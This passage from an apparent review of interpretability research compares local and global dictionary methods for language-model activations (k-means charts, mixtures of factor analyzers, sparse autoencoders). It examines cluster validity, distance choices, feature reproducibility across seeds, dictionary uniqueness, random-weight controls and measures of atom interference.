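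## Where the methods agree and differ, and what they all assume

All seven approaches replace a cloud of activations with a smaller set of points, directions and coefficients. They differ in their definition of "local" and in what they make sparse.

| Approach | What "local" means | Measure of closeness | Number of directions | What is sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Mabrok) | The k activations closest to a given one | Euclidean distance | Number kept not stated; estimated dimension 15–22 | Nothing |
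| Stored points (Yu and colleagues; Leask and colleagues) | Anchors near the activation; ITDA has no distance limit | Euclidean distance; inner product in ITDA | 128–4,096 anchors; 17,939 atoms in one ITDA dictionary | Weights on the stored points |
| Charts (Javidnia) | A k-means cluster and its borders | Euclidean distance | 32 per cluster | Nothing |
| Dictionary in each cluster (Javidnia) | A k-means cluster | Euclidean distance for clusters; loss gradients to weight pairs of atoms | Usually 256 atoms per cluster | Coefficients on the atoms |
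| Mixture of factor analyzers (Shafran and colleagues) | A Gaussian region | Likelihood, which allows for each region's shape | 10 per region | Choice of region |
| Changes of meaning (*Invariant Atoms*) | Rewrites of one sentence | Difference from the anchor sentence, in standardised coordinates | 256 shared atoms | Coefficients, 32 of them nonzero |
| Global SAE (Zaher and colleagues) | Nothing in the dictionary; nearest neighbours for the geometry | Squared reconstruction error | 16,000 to a million atoms | Coefficients on the atoms |

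They also differ in how the researchers tested them.

| Approach | Stability checks | Null control | Changes activations in the running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | A second estimator; six models | None reported | No |
| Stored points | ITDA dictionaries from five copies of each model | None reported | Only to substitute ITDA's reconstructions |
| Charts | Bootstrap; five seeds with clusters fixed; several settings | Random bases | No |
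| Dictionary in each cluster | Five seeds; six dictionary settings | None reported | No |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Three kinds of starting centre | None, but a single factor analysis for comparison | Yes |
| Changes of meaning | Five runs from one start | Random directions; inactive atoms; shuffled coefficients | Yes |
| Global SAE | Other text; left-out blocks of layers | Scaling exponents shifted along the layers | Not in this study, but Engels and colleagues did |

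Mabrok estimated a dimension from the data. The other researchers chose 10, 32 or 256 directions in advance, and their procedures would also have run with different numbers, so the numbers of directions are not all estimates of the same quantity.

Curvature, shearing and holonomy describe the cloud of activations, but no experiment has yet shown that the model's output depends on them. Interference is linked to the output only weakly, through the loss gradients.

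Most of the approaches also assume that the clusters exist, that Euclidean distance is the right measure, that a reproducible fit is a true one, and that overlapping atoms interfere.

### Clusters without gaps

K-means also divides clouds without gaps, so researchers need other ways to tell whether clusters are real. One is to cluster two samples of activations separately and check whether both clusterings group the same points together. On an evenly filled disc with k = 2, every cut through the centre is equally good, so the two samples give cuts at unrelated angles. These cuts agree on 75% of the points on average, compared with about 50% for random labels and nearly 100% for two well-separated clumps.

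Stable clusters can still be artificial. When k-means splits points spread evenly along a line into two clusters, two samples of 1,000 give nearly the same border, and only about 1% of the points change cluster. The border is stable because it falls near the middle of the line, even though there is no gap there. Activation clouds are often elongated, so many of their k-means borders could be stable for the same reason.

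A second check compares the real data with surrogates, which are artificial points with the same mean and covariance but no clusters. The result depends on the kind of surrogate. With k = 2, k-means leaves 36% of the variance unexplained for a one-dimensional Gaussian but only 25% for evenly spread points, so evenly spread points would pass the check against a Gaussian surrogate despite having no clusters. Passing against several kinds of unclustered surrogate would be stronger evidence of clusters.

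The most direct way to check for a gap between two neighbouring clusters is to project held-out activations from both onto the line through their centres and count how many fall near the border. A clear dip in the count there supports two groups, but the absence of a dip doesn't rule them out, because two equally large Gaussian groups produce no dip until their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

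Neither Javidnia nor Shafran and colleagues report these checks, but the latter's reconstruction errors hint that activations are spread evenly rather than in tight clumps. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, k-means had an error of 1.53 with about 1,000 clusters, 1.27 with 8,000 and 1.10 with 32,000. On an evenly spread cloud of m dimensions, the error falls as k^(−2/m), where k is the number of clusters. With m = 21, an error of 1.53 would fall to 1.26 and then 1.10, almost exactly as observed. If the layer consisted of a few thousand tight clumps of similar size, the error should drop sharply as k reached their number and then level off.

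Three values of k aren't enough to settle the question. Clumps of very different sizes could also produce a gradual decline, and word frequencies vary enormously.

Defenders of local methods can argue that the regions need no gaps between them, just as an atlas can be accurate even though its page edges divide continents. This is a good argument for reconstruction, where each region only has to be simple enough to describe. It is less convincing for claims about the number of clusters, the borders between them or the loops they form, because all of these change with k.

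Another reply is that the clusters have recognisable contents. Shafran and colleagues cite earlier work in which activations grouped by meaning instead of covering the space evenly, and their annotators labelled regions consistently. A region for the word "National" may well be a real clump, since every occurrence of the word starts from the same input vector. A region for film genres could also be a clump, or it could be an arbitrary piece of a continuum of texts about entertainment, and it would get a sensible label in either case.

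Mabrok also reports that low-dimensional projections show increasingly distinct clusters in later layers. Such projections are weaker evidence, because some projection methods produce clusters even when the original points have none.

### Distance and the dominant mean direction

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose that SAE features should serve as "atomic interpretable units", with one feature for each concept. They also found that activations in every layer of several language models gathered around one dominant mean direction. By one measure, the activations typically covered 5–15% of the sphere of possible directions.

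Zhang and Wang argue that this forces an SAE's encoder directions to be nearly perpendicular to the mean, because a feature aligned with the mean would be active on almost every input. The median angles were 88–93°, but random directions in 768 dimensions are also typically within about 2° of perpendicular to the mean, so these angles are weak evidence for their explanation. A large negative bias could also keep an aligned feature inactive on most inputs.

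The dominant direction affects some methods much more than others. Centring subtracts the same vector from every activation, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. It therefore has no effect on k-means, TwoNN or PCA with the mean removed, but it can greatly change comparisons based on angles.

Suppose the mean activation is (10, 0), and three activations are A = (10, 1), B = (10, 3) and C = (10, −1). The cosine similarity of A and B is 0.982, and that of A and C is 0.980, so A seems almost equally close to both. After subtracting the mean, these cosines become 1 and −1, because B points in the same direction as A and C points the opposite way. The Euclidean distances from A to B and from A to C are both 2 before and after the subtraction. ITDA doesn't centre activations, so the mean influences which stored points it selects.

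Rescaling the coordinates also changes Euclidean distances. Suppose four equally common groups of activations lie at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 1). With k = 2, the best k-means solution separates them by the first coordinate. Dividing the first coordinate by 8 makes the best solution separate them by the second, and the leading PCA direction also switches from the first coordinate to the second. If the first coordinate reflected position in the text and the second reflected the text's subject, the scale would determine whether k-means grouped the activations by position or by subject.

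Whitening gives every direction the same variance, which keeps high-variance directions from dominating distances but gives noisy directions as much weight as meaningful ones. If only 20 of 3,072 directions carry meaningful variation, the other 3,052 account for 99.3% of the average squared distance after whitening, so neighbourhoods depend mostly on noise.

Angles between subspaces and atoms also depend on the relative scale of the axes. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis by a factor of 4 turns them into (4, 1) and (4, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.88. Shearing, holonomy and coherence therefore depend on the choice of units as well as on the activations, and in the residual stream that choice is partly arbitrary.

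Javidnia clusters activations by distance, which depends mostly on high-variance directions, but uses loss gradients to weight pairs of atoms. A cluster may therefore group activations that differ in a low-variance direction to which the loss is very sensitive.

There are still reasons to use Euclidean distance. Any invertible linear map keeps flat surfaces flat and preserves their dimension, so some conclusions don't depend on the units. Euclidean distance is also the natural choice for some questions. Zaher and colleagues used it to predict how fast an SAE's reconstruction error falls, and that error is a squared Euclidean distance. The nearest regions in Shafran and colleagues' mixtures also often shared a theme, so closeness appears to carry some information about meaning.

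The best alternative depends on what the geometry is used to study. Llama's blocks rescale each activation to a standard length before processing it, which is a reason to compare directions when studying what information the next block can use. Distances based on the change in the model's output would suit questions about behaviour, but they take more computation. Where the choice is unclear, researchers could repeat an analysis with raw, centred unit-length and standardised activations, and check which results hold for all three.

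### When a reproducible fit is wrong

A method can return the same answer every time without finding the features. Suppose two independent features have equal variance and directions 60° apart. PCA finds one direction halfway between them and a second at right angles to the first. The variances along these directions differ by a factor of three, so the result is very stable, but neither direction matches a feature's direction.

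SAEs could in principle avoid this problem because they don't require perpendicular atoms, but different training runs learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

The researchers matched features between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

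Some unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a single SAE evidently misses some interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

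Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced agreement between SAEs, and longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs agreed more than top-k SAEs. Earlier studies found over 90% agreement between small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows how much the training budget affects whether two SAEs learn the same features. It counts a feature as matched if its cosine with some feature of the other SAE is above 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 features and different starting weights, the share of matched features rose during training to 20% after 200 million activations. For two SAEs with the same starting weights but different data orders, it fell to 30%. A shared start can therefore inflate agreement even after long training. The same caveat applies to the atom matching in *Invariant Atoms*, where all five runs began from the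 same directions.

In the same experiments, SAEs trained repeatedly on just 12,288 distinct activations had matched shares of 0.004% and 0.3% for the two sizes tested. This is a concern for local dictionaries, since Javidnia's use only 512 gradient samples per cluster. Those dictionaries are much smaller than the SAEs, which may help, but the published seed tests compare summary scores and not the atoms.

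Unstable features may still span stable subspaces. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the leading subspace fitted to one SAE's features also approximates features from other seeds well, including unstable ones. Runs would then differ mainly in how they mix directions within the same subspace. This fits the general ambiguity of local bases and supports Shafran and colleagues' decision to interpret whole subspaces, but it doesn't justify the names given to individual atoms.

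### When a dictionary is unique

There are also theoretical reasons to hope for a unique dictionary. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) combine two sets of results. Networks trained for classification recover the underlying features of their data up to a linear mixture, and compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions for undoing that mixture. When those conditions hold, the features are unique except for their order. In an earlier version, Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat controversial to assume the data come from a set of true underlying variables.

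Uniqueness of the codes and uniqueness of the dictionary are separate questions. If the atoms are known, every code with m active atoms is unique as long as any 2m atoms are linearly independent. If they aren't independent, some combination of at most 2m atoms with nonzero weights equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side gives two codes for the same activation. In a ten-dimensional local subspace, any 11 atoms are linearly dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary can't guarantee unique codes with more than five active atoms.

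Finding the atoms from data also requires them to occur in varied combinations. Suppose each activation combines two of three independent atoms a, b and c, with coefficients of either sign. The activations then lie on three planes, one for each pair. The plane containing a and b meets the plane containing a and c along the line through a, which identifies that atom. The other two can be found the same way.

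Now suppose there are four linearly independent atoms, a, b, c and d, and each activation combines either a with b or c with d. The activations then lie on two planes that meet only at zero. Any two directions that span the first plane can replace a and b without changing the reconstruction or the number of active atoms. A penalty on coefficient size may still single out one pair, but that choice would come partly from the penalty.

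This problem could be worse within a cluster. Activations in one cluster often share a subject or a word, so some atoms may always be active together there, even if they occur separately elsewhere. One advantage of a global dictionary over local ones is that it is trained on more combinations.

If the 256 atoms in the *Invariant Atoms* dictionary are linearly independent, the coefficients of an exact reconstruction are unique, but this doesn't rule out a different set of 256 atoms that would work just as well. The proofs also assume that training finds the best solution, whereas Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss.

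### Controls with random weights

Even a unique and reproducible fit might describe the text more than the model. One way to check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers, run the same text through the model, and repeat the analysis. This null control keeps the architecture and the statistics of the text but removes everything the model learned.

Some structure should remain in an untrained model, because each word in the vocabulary still has its own random input vector. Occurrences of "National" would probably lie close together, and a mixture of factor analyzers could give them a region that annotators would label correctly. Some broad themes might also appear, because attention with random weights mixes in vectors from earlier words, and texts about films, for example, share many words.

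An interpretable region is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the concept. None of the seven approaches includes a control using a model with random weights in its published tests. Such a control would be especially useful for dimension estimates, the contents of regions and the overlap between ITDA dictionaries.

The result for a trained model can still be true even if a model with random weights gets a similar score. The trained model could have learned to use a clump that the input vectors create anyway, and tests of the model's output can detect this use. When Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a centroid, the trained model wrote fluently about the region's topic. An untrained model can't write fluent text, so steering tests provide evidence of this use that labels alone can't.

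### Overlap and interference

Atoms interfere only when they are active together, a condition that Javidnia's interference energy ignores. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build it into their measure. They define the effective interference between atoms i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the inner product of the two atoms, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their coefficients on those inputs.

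For example, suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.6, occur together on 1% of inputs, and have an average product of 2. Their effective interference is 0.012. Another pair has an overlap of 0.1 and the same average product, but occurs together on half of all inputs, so its effective interference is 0.1. This is about eight times that of the first pair, although the overlap is a sixth as large.

These terms come from expanding the squared length of the reconstruction. If two atoms with an overlap of 0.6 both have a coefficient of 1, the squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + 1.2 = 3.2. With an overlap of −0.6, it is 0.8. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive term constructive and a negative one destructive, but caution that the labels don't indicate whether the reconstruction gets better or worse.

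In four types of SAE trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 atoms, the total squared overlap between atoms rose during training, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. A researcher who measured only overlap would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

The design of the encoder explains part of this. The simplest SAE they study uses the same unit vectors to encode and decode, with no bias. It estimates zᵢ by projecting the activation onto atom i. If atom j is also active, the projection is zᵢ + ρᵢⱼzⱼ instead of zᵢ, and training pushes ρᵢⱼ towards zero to remove the error. Atoms that never occur together don't cause this error, so training doesn't discourage them from overlapping.

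More flexible encoders can tolerate overlap between active atoms. Suppose the overlap is 0.6 and both coefficients average 1 when both atoms are active.

- A bias of −0.6 removes the average error. If zⱼ is 0.5 or 1.5 on a particular input, an error of 0.3 remains.
- Multiplying the encoder vector by 0.625 also corrects the average, because 1.6 × 0.625 = 1.
- A separate encoder vector can ignore the other atom altogether, as the exact probes for linearly independent atoms do.

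Costa and Tolooshams found signs of all three in trained SAEs. With separate encoder and decoder vectors, constructive and destructive terms together amounted to about 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, but the encoder vectors responded little to the other atoms that were often active at the same time. Readouts can therefore be accurate even when active atoms overlap heavily.

The same caution applies to Javidnia's interference energy, and to the jamming index when it serves as a proxy for that energy. But effective interference leaves out the model's predictions, and Costa and Tolooshams state that it doesn't measure effects on behaviour.

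A direct measure of functional interference would ask whether the effects of two atoms add up. For an activation x, atoms a and b and loss L, one can run the model four times and compute

L(x + a + b) − L(x + a) − L(x + b) + L(x)

The result is zero if the change from adding both atoms equals the sum of the separate changes. It can be nonzero even when the atoms are perpendicular. For example, if the loss is the product of the first two coordinates and x is zero, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone doesn't change the loss, but adding both raises it by 1. Javidnia's formula would give this pair an interference of zero.

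Zhang and Wang give an example of the opposite case, in which two atoms overlap strongly but are rarely active together. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, one atom responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. In the sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each direction at positions where neither atom was active, both directions raised the score of the same target word, and their effects on the output had a cosine of 0.94. The overlap reflects a shared effect on the model, which the SAE has split between two contexts.

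That example also helps defend geometric measures, because the overlap correctly indicated that the two atoms do similar things, even though it didn't show interference. More broadly, Zhang and Wang found that atoms with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

Overlap may also reveal a risk that effective interference does not capture. Two atoms that never occur together in the sample have zero effective interference, but they could occur together in unusual or deliberately constructed inputs. Costa and Tolooshams cite work linking patterns of interference to adversarial examples.
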